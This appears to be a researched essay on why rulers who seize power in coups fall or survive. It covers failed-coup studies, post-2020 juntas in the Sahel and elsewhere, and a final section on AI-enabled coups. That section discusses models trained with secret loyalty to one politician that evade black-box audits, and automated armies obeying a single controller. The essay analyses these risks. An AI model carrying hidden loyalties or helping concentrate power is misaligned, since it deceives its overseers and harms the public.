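Surviving a coup attempt seems to strengthen rulers more clearly. In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, with 139 failed coups. They scored how far power rested with the dictator personally on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale uses eight indicators, four about the security forces, such as whether the dictator has a presidential guard loyal only to him, and four about the ruling party, such as whether he alone fills high offices.

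The score rises by 0.009 on average in a year without a coup attempt, and by 0.06 in a year when the dictator survives one. Among dictators who survived a single attempt, the predicted score rose 36%, from 0.366 before the attempt to 0.497 two years later.

According to Timoneda and colleagues, a failed coup reveals the ruler's enemies, because it forces officers to choose sides. It also makes insiders who stayed out of the plot more willing to accept measures that protect the ruler, since they see that a rival faction could have taken their places.

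Algeria fits this account. After Zbiri's tanks failed to reach the capital, Boumédiène abolished the army's general staff, took command of the armed forces and purged several former guerrilla leaders. The council shrank from 26 members to 14 by 1970, and his score rose from 0.43 to 0.59.

Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone went further. In March 1971 his army commander, John Bangura, who had helped bring him to office three years earlier, joined a coup that nearly succeeded. Within days Stevens had signed a defence pact with Guinea and brought in 200 to 300 Guinean soldiers to protect him. He paid the loyal part of his own army to accept the Guineans and be disarmed. Bangura was tried and executed, and Stevens built a new paramilitary force to balance the army. His score rose from 0.25 to 0.58, and he stayed in power until he retired in 1985.

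Rulers who survive a coup may have been stronger to begin with, so the coup may explain little of any later rise in their personal power. To check this, Timoneda and colleagues compared 23 rulers who survived coups with a weighted mixture of 39 who at some point lost power to one, choosing the weights so that the two groups looked alike beforehand. A year after the failed coup, the survivors' personal power score was 0.06 higher. Failed assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil wars had no such effect, so the rise isn't a response to danger in general. The comparison assumes that luck largely decides whether a coup succeeds, but a ruler's strength surely plays a part too.

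The effect is weaker over the long run. It is only about 0.04 to 0.06 across the whole period in models that compare each ruler with himself at other times, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Most of it comes from increased control over the security forces, which is significant even without counting purges. The increase in control over the party is smaller and not significant.

By contrast, Thyne and Powell found that failed coups can push dictators towards democracy, because surviving rulers try to remove the grievances behind the plot. Timoneda and colleagues reply that sharing power would make it easier for the ruler's rivals to organise.

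A dictator with more personal power isn't necessarily safer, though. After a failed coup in 1975, Muammar Gaddafi sidelined the officers' council that had governed Libya with him, but he faced further coup attempts in 1980 and 1993. PoliSciData's *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics*, a summary of research on autocracies between 1946 and 2010, reports that elites use insider coups to replace a ruler with little personal power. As his power grows they turn to coups against the whole regime, and when it peaks they turn to assassination.

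Svolik likewise argues that established autocrats are rarely overthrown by their own inner circle. An invasion removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. Concentrating power probably reduces a usurper's most common danger, a coup from within, and leaves dangers that are rarer but tend to be deadlier.

### Whether the country explains both the coup and the fall

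In all of these explanations, seizing power itself affects a ruler's chances of keeping it. The rival explanation is that usurpers mostly rule poor and unstable countries, where any ruler would be at risk of losing office.

Coups are certainly concentrated in some countries. Fifteen countries had 194 of the 491 attempts since 1950 in the data used in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, while South Africa had none. If income has the effect that Londregan and Poole found, poverty alone would make usurpers fall far more often than the leaders of rich democracies.

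Bolivia alone affects the results of Sudduth's models. Its rulers' odds of falling to a coup were about 50 times those of similar dictators elsewhere. Giving Bolivia its own term in the model lowers coup leaders' relative odds of falling to another coup in their first year from 0.31 to 0.21. Without that term, some of Bolivia's instability looks like a consequence of how its rulers took power.

But poverty is a poor explanation of why some dictators fall and others don't. Income has no significant effect on coups in Sudduth's models, which cover only dictatorships. Galetovic and Sanhueza (2000), in *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, also found that the level of income had only a weak effect in autocracies. A recent recession had a larger effect, raising the probability of a coup attempt by 47% on average. If that increase is proportional, a 4% chance of an attempt in a normal year would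 rise to about 6% after a recession.

The recession result suggests a better version of the rival explanation. Coups tend to happen in bad times, which the new ruler then inherits. Even if the coup itself had no effect, the ruler would be in danger at first and become safer as the economy recovered. That is the pattern in Goemans's model, so the fact that a usurper's extra risk fades isn't good evidence that seizing power caused the risk.

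A permanently unstable country would not produce the same pattern as easily, because rulers there should face about as much danger in their eighth year as in their first, unless the weakest usurpers had already fallen.

Most of the coup leaders' extra risk disappears in Zhu's adjusted estimates, which also supports the rival explanation. But these estimates adjust for regimes that the coup leaders created, so they overstate how much the country alone explains.

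A better test would compare countries where a coup succeeded with similar countries where one narrowly failed. Both groups would have had officers willing to attempt a coup, and often a similar crisis behind it, so differences between the countries would matter less. But the test would still compare a new ruler with an old one who had just survived and was using the failed coup to concentrate power. Even a perfect version would show only how a usurper's chances of staying in power compare with those of the ruler he tried to replace, not how he would have fared if he had come to office by the rules.

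## How leaders who took power in coups since 2020 have fared

Archigos stops at the end of 2015, so the rulers who have seized power since then provide a test of its pattern. Twelve coups succeeded between January 2020 and early December 2026, eleven in Africa and one in Myanmar. One or two of the leaders they brought in have since lost power by force, depending on how one counts. This share is lower than in the historical record, mostly because the coups are so recent. The earliest took place in August 2020.

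### Which leaders count

Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup attempt only if soldiers or other members of the state's own elite openly break the law to remove the ruler. This excludes the Taliban, who took Kabul in August 2021, and the rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Asad in Syria in December 2024, though both would count as irregular entries in Archigos. It also excludes the autocoup by Kais Saied, Tunisia's elected president, who suspended parliament in July 2021.

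Recent entries in any coup list need checking. Powell and Thyne tentatively added a mutiny in Niger on the day it happened, 29 August 2026, and warn that coming updates will bring substantial revisions. The *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, has a larger list of 1,161 coups, failed attempts and conspiracies since 1945. The Cline Center withdrew one version because a single event was wrongly labelled a "conspiracy". The event's identifier contains Guinea-Bissau's country code and the date 26 November 2025, when soldiers took power there.

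Press totals are even less strict. ADF Magazine, published by US Africa Command, reported military takeovers in 11 African countries since 2020. It names nine countries where soldiers succeeded, and reaches 11 only by counting Benin and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the attempts failed.

| Country | Leader | Took power | Kind of coup | Reported attempts to remove the leader | Election since | Outcome |
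| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mali | Bah N'Daw | Sept 2020 | Installed after a regime-changing coup | Coup, May 2021 | None | Removed |
| Mali | Assimi Goïta | Aug 2020 or May 2021 | Reshuffling (2021) | Alleged plots, 2022 and 2025; rebel offensive, 2026 | None | In office |
| Myanmar | Min Aung Hlaing | Feb 2021 | Regime-changing | Civil war | Army-backed party won a staged vote, 2025–26 | Not removed |
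| Chad | Mahamat Déby | Apr 2021 | Reshuffling | Attack on the palace, Jan 2025 | Won, May 2024 | Not removed |
| Guinea | Mamady Doumbouya | Sept 2021 | Regime-changing | None listed | Won, Dec 2025 | Not removed |
| Sudan | Abdel Fattah al-Burhan | Oct 2021 | Arguably an autocoup | War with his former deputy since Apr 2023 | None | Not removed |
| Burkina Faso | Paul-Henri Damiba | Jan 2022 | Regime-changing | Coup, Sept 2022 | None | Removed |
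| Burkina Faso | Ibrahim Traoré | Sept 2022 | Reshuffling | Alleged attempts, Sept 2023 and Jan 2026 | None | In office |
| Niger | Abdourahamane Tiani | July 2023 | Regime-changing | Mutiny, Aug 2026 | None | In office |
| Gabon | Brice Oligui Nguema | Aug 2023 | Hard to classify | None listed | Won, Apr 2025 | Not removed |
| Madagascar | Michael Randrianirina | Oct 2025 | Regime-changing | None listed | None | Not removed |
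| Guinea-Bissau | Horta Inta-A | Nov 2025 | Regime-changing | None listed | Postponed to Nov 2028 | In office |

"In office" means that news reports from August 2026 or later show the leader still ruling. For example, KOACI's *Mali : Face aux chefs coutumiers, Assimi Goïta estime que la réponse militaire* (2026) reports that Goïta addressed traditional chiefs in early December. "Not removed" means only that coup records show no successful attempt, so the leader could have resigned or died naturally.

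Classifying a coup sometimes requires judgement. Mahamat Déby's military council dissolved Chad's government and parliament after rebels killed his father, President Idriss Déby, but Mahamat kept his father's coalition. Oligui Nguema also dissolved Gabon's institutions, but he commanded the guard of the president he overthrew and belongs to the same family.

### Two out of twelve, or one out of ten

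Two of the twelve entries are doubtful. After the August 2020 coup, Mali's officers made N'Daw, a retired colonel, transitional president, and their leader, Goïta, became vice-president. Eight months later N'Daw left two of the coup's officers out of a new cabinet, and Goïta's men arrested him. According to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), the same soldiers who had appointed N'Daw overthrew him.

Either N'Daw ruled Mali until a coup removed him, or Goïta was the effective leader from the start. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters "or their agents" hold power for a week, so the first coup qualifies on both readings. Archigos lists only one leader at a time, so it has to be coded one way or the other. N'Daw tried to choose his own cabinet, which suggests that he had some real power, but how quickly he lost it suggests that he didn't have much.

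Burhan had chaired Sudan's ruling council since 2019, sharing power with civilians. In October 2021 he arrested the civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, and dissolved the government. If Burhan is counted as the effective leader from 2019, the 2021 takeover was an autocoup and he was not a new entrant.

Dropping both men leaves ten leaders, of whom only Damiba has lost power irregularly (10%). Keeping both gives two removals out of twelve (17%). The ten-leader list fits the definition of an effective leader slightly better, but the rate is clearly fragile, because one Malian president accounts for the second removal.

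### How the group compares with the past

The number of post-2020 coup leaders removed so far is better compared with the number that historical rates would have produced by now, given when each leader took power. The 51% of earlier usurpers who eventually fell irregularly is not a fair comparison, because most of the recent group is still in power.

In Goemans's model, a usurper who runs an autocracy has about a 9% chance of falling irregularly within one year and a 21% chance within five. Inta-A took power a year ago, so he adds 0.09 to the expected number of removals. Damiba took power almost five years ago, so he adds about 0.2, regardless of what happened to him afterwards. The first row of the table is the sum for all the leaders, with Goemans's curve extended at the same pace for those who took power more than five years ago. The next two rows use the yearly rates in Zhu's thesis.

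| Historical rate | Expected removals, ten leaders | Expected removals, twelve leaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usurpers in autocracies (Goemans) | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Coup leaders, 7.5 per 100 years in power (Zhu) | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Leaders who came in by the rules, 2.4 per 100 years (Zhu) | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Actual removals | 1 | 2 |

The actual numbers are close to Goemans's and below Zhu's rate for coup leaders. They are also close to Zhu's rate for leaders who came in by the rules, so they don't show whether seizing power is still dangerous. If coup leaders still faced Zhu's 7.5 rate, a group of ten like this one would have at most one removal about 22% of the time. If they faced the 2.4 rate of leaders who came in by the rules, the group would have at least one removal about 62% of the time. With one removal out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share removed runs from under 1% to about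 45%.

One more event would change the picture. Had the mutineers in Niger won in August 2026, the ten-leader count would have doubled.

These rulers' fates are linked. The two removals brought two of the other rulers on the list to power. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger also belong to the same alliance, fight some of the same insurgents and look to Russia for help, so a change in Russian policy could endanger all three rulers at once.

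The timing fits the historical pattern better than the totals do. Both removals came within the first nine months, and no leader who lasted a year has fallen since, over roughly 30 years of combined rule. This fits Goemans's model, in which most of a usurper's extra danger comes at the start. But Sudduth found that a coup leader's risk of another coup grows again later, and it is too early to check that for the recent leaders, because only five of them have passed their fifth anniversary in power.

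Coups have also become rarer. Zhu cites 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024 in Powell and Thyne's data, or over three a year. The twelve since January 2020 average fewer than two a year. Historical rates that include the Cold War may therefore overstate the risk of a coup for today's leaders, however they took office.

### Burkina Faso and Guinea

Damiba and Doumbouya were both lieutenant-colonels in West African armies who overthrew elected presidents less than five months apart. Damiba held power for 249 days, while Doumbouya has been in power for over five years and has won an election.

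Damiba overthrew President Roch Marc Christian Kaboré on 24 January 2022, promising to do better against the jihadist groups that controlled much of the countryside. The attacks continued, and in late September insurgents ambushed a supply convoy on its way to the besieged town of Djibo. On 30 September Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who had supported Damiba's coup, overthrew him. Like Damiba, Traoré justified his coup by pointing to the failure to stop the insurgency.

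This is a clear example of the danger a ruler faces from their own side. Sudduth and Bell found that overthrowing a regime gives leaders no clear protection against it.

Damiba went into exile in Togo, which has since sent him back. According to AfricaLog's *Le rétablissement de la peine de mort pourrait-il concerner Paul-Henri Damiba ?* (2026), Burkina Faso accuses him of masterminding an attempt on 3 January 2026 to overthrow and kill Traoré, and has since restored the death penalty. Traoré's government has also pursued dozens of people abroad over alleged terrorism offences, according to Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso Targets Critics in Exile* (2026).

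In Guinea, President Alpha Condé had changed the constitution to allow himself a third term. According to allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Joins a List of Recent Coups in West Africa*, this polarised the country and eroded trust in its electoral institutions. Doumbouya, who commanded the army's special forces, arrested Condé on 5 September 2021. Doumbouya faced no insurgency, so his soldiers could not blame him for breaking a promise to defeat one.

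Doumbouya also moved against a powerful colleague who could have challenged him, General Sadiba Koulibaly, once the army's chief of staff and the junta's second-in-command. Koulibaly went to Cuba as a diplomat. After he came back, a military court convicted him of desertion in June 2024, and he died in custody days later.

The transition's charter barred its leaders from standing for office, but the new constitution that voters approved in a September 2025 referendum removed this ban. Doumbouya entered the race in early November, according to Channels TV, and won the vote on 28 December. Condé and the best-known opposition leader, Cellou Dalein Diallo, were abroad and not on the ballot.

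Doumbouya's election can't explain why he outlasted Damiba, who held power for 249 days. Doumbouya passed that mark in May 2022, with no election in sight, and won his election more than four years after his coup. Mahamat Déby and Oligui Nguema had also outlasted Damiba before they won elections, Déby three years after taking power and Oligui Nguema after nineteen months. Only rulers who last long enough to hold an election can win one, so a simple comparison of elected and unelected coup leaders will make elections look protective whether or not they are.

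Elections may still help later, by leaving officers with a less convincing excuse for a coup and giving foreign governments a reason to resume aid. All three winners still count as irregular entrants, as Rawlings does.

### Why some have lasted and others haven't

Soldiers or paramilitaries have mounted, or are accused of plotting, at least eight attempts to remove leaders in the table. Two succeeded, removing N'Daw and Damiba. Seven of the eight were in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, the three countries where juntas took over during a large jihadist insurgency.

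In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, argues that the wars that brought the juntas to power also threaten them, and that the longer a war lasts, the harder it is to hold the army together. In his account, officers seize power because a civilian government is losing a war, then concentrate power in a small group while the war continues to go badly. Junior officers and frontline soldiers do most of the dying but have little influence over how the army fights, and their anger about the war turns against the rulers in the capital.

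Niger fits this account well. Tiani, who commanded the presidential guard, overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023 and blamed him for failing to contain the insurgents. Deaths rose under Tiani's government, to nearly 2,000 in 2025, and attacks reached the capital, Niamey, twice in the first half of 2026. Tiani became transitional president until at least 2030, dissolved the political parties and promoted officers with personal ties to him. In 2025 soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over poor living conditions and supply shortages, and detained the senior officers who came to negotiate.

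The mutiny of August 2026 was much more serious. According to the Associated Press account in ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026), fighting started around midnight at Niamey's airport, which houses an air base and the headquarters of Africa Corps, a Russian government force. Shooting also broke out near the presidential palace. Some of the mutineers came from the areas where jihadists had killed the most soldiers. The mutineers held out at the base for hours until Africa Corps joined the fight against them on the ground and from the air. Russia's ambassador gave Africa Corps much of the credit for defeating them.

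Africa Corps probably has only 200 to 300 people in Niger, about as many as the foreign soldiers Siaka Stevens brought into Sierra Leone from Guinea after the coup attempt of 1971. Such a force can be decisive when the ruler's own troops are fighting each other, because it has no stake in their disputes. But it also gives another government leverage over the ruler. An analyst interviewed in allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) concluded that the mutiny had left Tiani weaker and more dependent on Russia.

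Timoneda and colleagues' findings suggest the opposite, since rulers who survive a coup attempt usually tighten their control over the security forces. Tiani could tighten his control and still depend more on Russia. Which matters more for his safety depends on who threatens him next. Promoting personal allies is a sensible defence against a plot among generals, but the August mutiny came from young soldiers at the front, and such promotions do nothing for them.

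Ben Hammou's argument explains why soldiers rebel better than it explains why rulers fall. Mali's war has also gone badly. Jihadists began a fuel blockade in September 2025, and a rebel offensive on 25 April 2026 struck at the centre of the regime's power, according to Africa Intelligence's *Iyad ag Ghali's coalition and Goïta brace for a decisive showdown* (2026). Goïta responded by relying more heavily on Moscow, and he remains in power. Traoré has survived for more than four years in Burkina Faso, where the insurgency helped bring down two governments in 2022. N'Daw lost power after a quarrel over cabinet posts, and his fall had little to do with the fighting.

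Two other explanations are hard to rule out. Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso all had coups in the decade before 2020, so these may be countries where officers often rebel. Guinea-Bissau has a similar history, though, and no listed attempt against Inta-A in his first year. The count of attempts also depends partly on the juntas' own announcements. When Mali's government arrested two generals in August 2025 and blamed a French-backed plot, outsiders had no good way to tell whether it had foiled a coup or invented one to justify a purge. A successful coup is obvious from abroad, so the two removals are much firmer evidence than the other six attempts.

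Outside help can also decide whether a coup succeeds. Soldiers tried to seize power in Benin in December 2025 but failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened. No outside forces intervened when soldiers overthrew the governments of Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau that autumn.

None of the twelve leaders has handed power to an elected successor. Mali's officers began with an 18-month timetable, but by September 2026 Goïta had been in power for nearly six years without an election, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). Guinea-Bissau's junta promised a one-year transition, but on the first anniversary of its coup it postponed the vote until 26 November 2028. ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports that the decree cited a lack of the technical, material and financial means to hold a credible vote. Four days later the transitional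 council removed the rule that would have barred Inta-A and his prime minister from standing, according to allAfrica's *Guinée-Bissau : Les chefs de la transition éligibles à la présidentielle* (2026).

In the historical data, some leaders who seized power stepped down or lost a vote after a few years, which ended their risk of a coup. The leaders who took power since 2020 have closed off these ways of leaving, so they remain at risk of removal by their colleagues for as long as they stay.

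## Whether AI could replace the people a ruler depends on

Goïta, Tiani and the other officers who have seized power since 2020 are in danger from their colleagues because they can't rule without them. If AI systems did those colleagues' work, a ruler might avoid that danger.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the main version of this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Most of the study concerns how a small group might use AI to take power, but they also argue that a ruler who took power this way could then do without human supporters, including the closest allies, and might stay in power indefinitely.

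### How a ruler might stop needing people

Even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it governed.

AI that outperformed the best human experts, and could both do office work and control robots, would weaken this check. Developers could train it to obey one person, leaving no one in the army or civil service likely to refuse an order. Strikes would matter less because machines could do the strikers' jobs.

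MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give another reason such a regime might last. Human supporters change their minds and need successors, while an AI system's values could stay the same for as long as someone kept copying it, much as written constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries.

Coup leaders in Zhu's thesis lost power by force about 7.5 times per 100 years in office, and soldiers, officials and colleagues carry out about two-thirds of dictators' forced removals. As a rough estimate, if AI removed that danger and all the others stayed the same, the rate would drop to about 2.5, almost the same as for leaders who took office by the rules. A usurper's chance of going twenty years without being forced out would rise from about 21% to about 60%. Permanent rule would also require protection from rebels, assassins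 and foreign armies.

Even the smaller gain depends on three claims:

- Developers can build AI systems that stay loyal to one particular person.
- Those systems take over the work of soldiers and officials, and don't just help them do it.
- The ruler alone commands the systems.

Davidson and his colleagues wrote in April 2025 that their argument assumed AI far more capable than any that existed then. Their argument is therefore a forecast, and the evidence for each of its claims is still partial.

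### Loyalty to a person, an office or the law

Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small test models to be secretly loyal to a particular politician, and outside checks mostly missed the loyalty. Their paper, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, is the most direct evidence that developers can build loyalty into AI models.

Rulers should worry about this result as much as their opponents should. If a model can hide its loyalty to one politician, it can also hide its loyalty to somebody else. Forethought calls these "secret loyalties" and considers the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to introduce them. Like a dictator watching a cheering crowd, a ruler surrounded by apparently obedient machines could not tell real loyalty from pretended loyalty. The machines are worse in one respect, because a plotter has to win over human officers one at a time, whereas thousands of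 copies of a model would all share any secret loyalty its makers had put into it.

It also matters whether the systems obey a person or an office. Davidson suggests in the interview that current American law might allow military robots that follow the commander-in-chief. Such robots would protect a president only while they recognised him as president, and would obey a rival who took over the office. Plotters would therefore gain more from taking control of an automated army than a human one.

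Loyalty to a named individual avoids that problem but makes succession harder. The systems would need instructions on whom to obey if the ruler died or fell seriously ill. An heir who knew the whole army would switch to him automatically would have less reason to wait.

Forethought recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. This could stop someone from taking power, but it would do much less against a usurper who had already won. Most juntas suspend the constitution and rule by decree, so AI that followed the law might obey the usurper's decrees. Forethought acknowledges a version of this problem, saying it isn't obvious what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal.

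The legal scholar Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI is becoming a form of power that law and governments can't hold to account, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to it as democracies. If so, rulers probably wouldn't control the AI systems they relied on, whoever had built them.

### Which jobs machines have taken so far

In 2019, machines could not replace soldiers. Gartzke (2019) wrote in *Blood and robots* that tanks, artillery and aircraft had reduced the number of people in battle, but that nobody had been able to automate combat itself because it required so many human judgements.

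Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes the US Air Force's plans for one crewed aircraft to direct a handful of autonomous drones. The drones would replace human wingmen, who could question an order. The next step is a lead drone that receives a general objective and divides the work among the others, which moves the human one level further from the fighting. Torges sees no reason in principle why this process should stop before a single person is left at the top.

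These examples come from air combat, but the troops who decide coups are mostly on the ground, holding barracks, airports and palaces. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, thinks drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel in the near term. Von Knebel cites works from 2010 and 2014 for this forecast, so it is a poor guide to what machines can do now.

Von Knebel also argues that automated forces would make coups against autocrats less likely. The supporting evidence is mostly about rulers who needed mass armies and gave citizens the vote in return for military service. That is a good reason to think rulers would treat the public worse if they no longer needed conscripts, but it is much weaker evidence about the officers who stage coups.

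Governments have made bigger claims about replacing civilian officials. Gunitsky (2026) reports in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither government has shown that it can do this.

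The first jobs that machines take may also matter little to a ruler's safety. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters aren't real people. An artificial presenter won't hold up an anti-war sign on the air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022. But presenters don't overthrow governments, and the people who do, such as garrison commanders, are much harder to replace with machines.

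A ruler might not have to replace the whole army. In the interview, Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side and so do what they expect other soldiers to do. A small force can therefore win if the other soldiers expect it to. A modest number of loyal machines might protect a ruler by convincing human troops that a plot would fail. But a small automated unit under someone else's command could also convince them that a plot would succeed.

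Pressure to automate the military comes largely from rivalry between states. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), military leaders in an arms race will conclude that faster and potentially cheaper AI systems should replace human operators, and failing to adopt them may look irresponsible. This pressure is greatest in rich countries with powerful enemies, where coups are rare. Automation could remove a safeguard there. Davidson points out that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, so a president who wanted to rule unlawfully could expect little help from them.

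Most usurpers rule countries like Niger and Burkina Faso, which are poor and have no AI industry. Gunitsky notes that most autocracies can't build frontier AI and will have to rent it from abroad. The rulers with the most to gain from replacing their officers would therefore probably depend on foreign suppliers to do it.

### The people who run the systems

Gunitsky, who developed the argument in a *Foreign Affairs* article with the security expert Bruce Schneier, thinks even a ruler with a loyal automated army would depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain it. He and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and eventually sold the throne to the highest bidder. The engineers' work would be too technical for the ruler to judge. They would also influence which warnings the ruler received, so they could abandon the ruler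 without openly rebelling.

Gunitsky's best evidence is Russia's treatment of its IT workers. When many of them started to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government deferred their conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. It also gave them waivers when Putin ordered mobilisation that autumn.

This shows that the Kremlin badly wanted to keep its technicians, but not that they have any hold over Putin, since any government at war would want to keep them for ordinary economic reasons. An engineer who wanted to use such power would also need to work with someone who could take over the state, as praetorians did when they backed a rival emperor.

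Davidson and his colleagues reply to this objection that they expect AI to take over AI development, after which a few senior leaders could direct the systems without human engineers. Gunitsky says that AI systems won't run themselves for the foreseeable future, but also mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that they soon would. The digital praetorians are a serious problem for a ruler who automates while the systems still need human specialists, but progress in AI could shorten that period, and they would be a smaller problem for a ruler who automated later.

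Even AI that maintained itself would take instructions from somebody, who might not be the ruler. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) points out that states are legally responsible for military action but increasingly rely on companies for the models, computing power and interfaces behind it. A company's executives could have more influence over an automated army than the general who nominally commands it.

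Companies also have to deal with governments that can see them growing powerful. Mainly for this reason, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, gives only about an 8% probability to routes that involve just the leader of an AI company. The writer estimates a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will come to control humanity's future, mostly through routes that involve a head of government. These figures are rough personal judgements, and they assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Forethought published both this post and Torges's article, so their agreement with Davidson is weak confirmation.

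A group as small as the threshold of 25 people can still have internal politics. Algeria's Council of the Revolution had 26 members when Colonel Zbiri sent tanks towards the capital.

### Old problems in fewer hands

Svolik points out that nobody can enforce a ruler's promises to allies, an example of what political scientists call a commitment problem. Loyal machines would remove the problem without making those promises enforceable, because a ruler who needed no allies would have no reason to promise them anything.

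AI might also solve this problem by making promises enforceable. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could sign a treaty and verifiably constrain their automated militaries to obey it. A ruling group could in principle do something similar, for example by giving its army a rule against acting on any one member's orders alone. This would make a junta more stable without giving any one person supreme power. The group would have to adopt the rule early, because someone who already had sole command of the army would gain little by giving it up.

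A ruler who still needed engineers would have the same commitment problem with them. They would know that the ruler meant to replace them once the systems could run themselves, and nothing would prevent it. They would be in the same position as Major Atta and the other officers who helped Nimeiry take power in Sudan and soon lost their posts.

On paper, loyal machines would end the guardianship dilemma too, because they would neither overthrow a ruler nor stand aside during an uprising.

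But the dilemma concerns the people who can direct the force, and automation leaves fewer of them. When Tiani seized power in Niger, he needed the men of the presidential guard to go along. An officer in charge of an automated guard would have the same opportunity without having to persuade any soldiers. Torges makes this point about armies in general. Human soldiers occasionally refuse or delay a bad order, which keeps one corrupt commander from taking the whole force with him, whereas obedient machines would follow it. Control then becomes more centralized, and a plotter, a hacker or a faulty system that captured the central point of control would command the whole force.

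Torges looks for remedies in how states control nuclear weapons, which have also long put overwhelming force in the hands of a few people. Nuclear states authenticate orders, limit how much of the arsenal any one post can access, and require more than one person to approve a launch or allow subordinates to refuse an unlawful order. Torges expects commanders to accept authentication and access limits, which protect their own control, but to resist checks on the orders they give.

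Even limits on each post have a drawback for a usurper. If the ruler divides an automated army among five commanders, no single traitor can take all of it, but the ruler again has five powerful colleagues. If the ruler keeps all five parts, nobody can betray the regime from within, but anyone who captures the ruler's authority gets the whole army. Rulers have long faced this choice with their guards, but automation makes the consequences more extreme because each commander has more force and needs fewer people to use it.

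### While soldiers still matter

No army could replace all its soldiers with machines overnight. The most dangerous period for a ruler may be the years when the machines are not yet good enough to replace the officers, but the officers can already see that they will be replaced.

In Sudduth's model of purges, officers who expect to be weaker later have a reason to attempt a coup now. Suppose a coup would have a 30% chance of success today but only 5% once machines guarded the capital. By waiting, the officers would lose, on average, a quarter of the value of a successful coup. To prevent a coup, the ruler would have to give them benefits worth at least that much immediately. A promise of later benefits wouldn't be enough, since the ruler would soon have no need to keep it.

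Gartzke describes the same logic between countries. A rising power can't commit to offering moderate terms once it is strong, so a declining power may prefer to fight while it still can.

Officers might not act. They may want the machines themselves, particularly in an army like Niger's, whose frontline soldiers have been dying in large numbers. Automation could also come in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify the risks of a coup. And Sudduth's model treats the officers as one group that knows the odds, while real officers have to guess what their colleagues will do. But officers could also act on a mistaken belief about the future, and a rumour that the ruler planned to disband a regiment might be enough to prompt them.

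No ruler has yet tried to replace an army with machines, so the nearest evidence is about officials. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and, according to Gunitsky, flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Evidently, people whose cooperation a state still needs can defeat a system that threatens them, at least when it threatens only their illicit income. It is less clear whether they could do so against a ruler who cared more about the outcome.

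Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, is more pessimistic. Officials who delay, leak and refuse to cooperate have long been a check on rulers, and Nagawa expects autocrats with AI surveillance to root them out. The Chinese case suggests that officials have a much better chance of stopping a monitoring system before it works well than afterwards.

How a ruler handles such resistance probably depends on how strong the existing elites are. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire 2026) discusses a book about dictators who opened their economies, which threatened party officials and officers who had benefited from state control. Dictators with strong elites needed their support, and often compensated them for the reforms by cracking down on their rivals, as Mexico's presidents did. About half of all autocracies became more repressive after liberalising. By the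 same reasoning, a ruler who automated the state while the army was still powerful would have to compensate the generals, perhaps partly by repressing the opposition.

Kaire also thinks AI could create new allies for the ruler. Under Xi Jinping, China has put one of Xi's closest allies in charge of its Central Science and Technology Commission. It has promoted AI firms that follow Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. People who owe their success to Xi could give him another base of support and make him less dependent on the established elites. Kaire says we don't yet know how far this goes.

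In that case, Xi would still depend on people, but he would have chosen them. That is some protection, but other rulers have chosen badly. Salvador Allende made Augusto Pinochet commander of the Chilean army less than three weeks before Pinochet overthrew him.

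## Which threats would remain for a ruler who holds power with AI

If a ruler's soldiers and officials were all loyal machines, none of them would plot a coup. Crowds, rebels, assassins and foreign armies would still be dangerous, because they can act from outside the regime. By Sudduth and Bell's count, these outside threats brought down 102 of the 270 dictators who lost power against their will.

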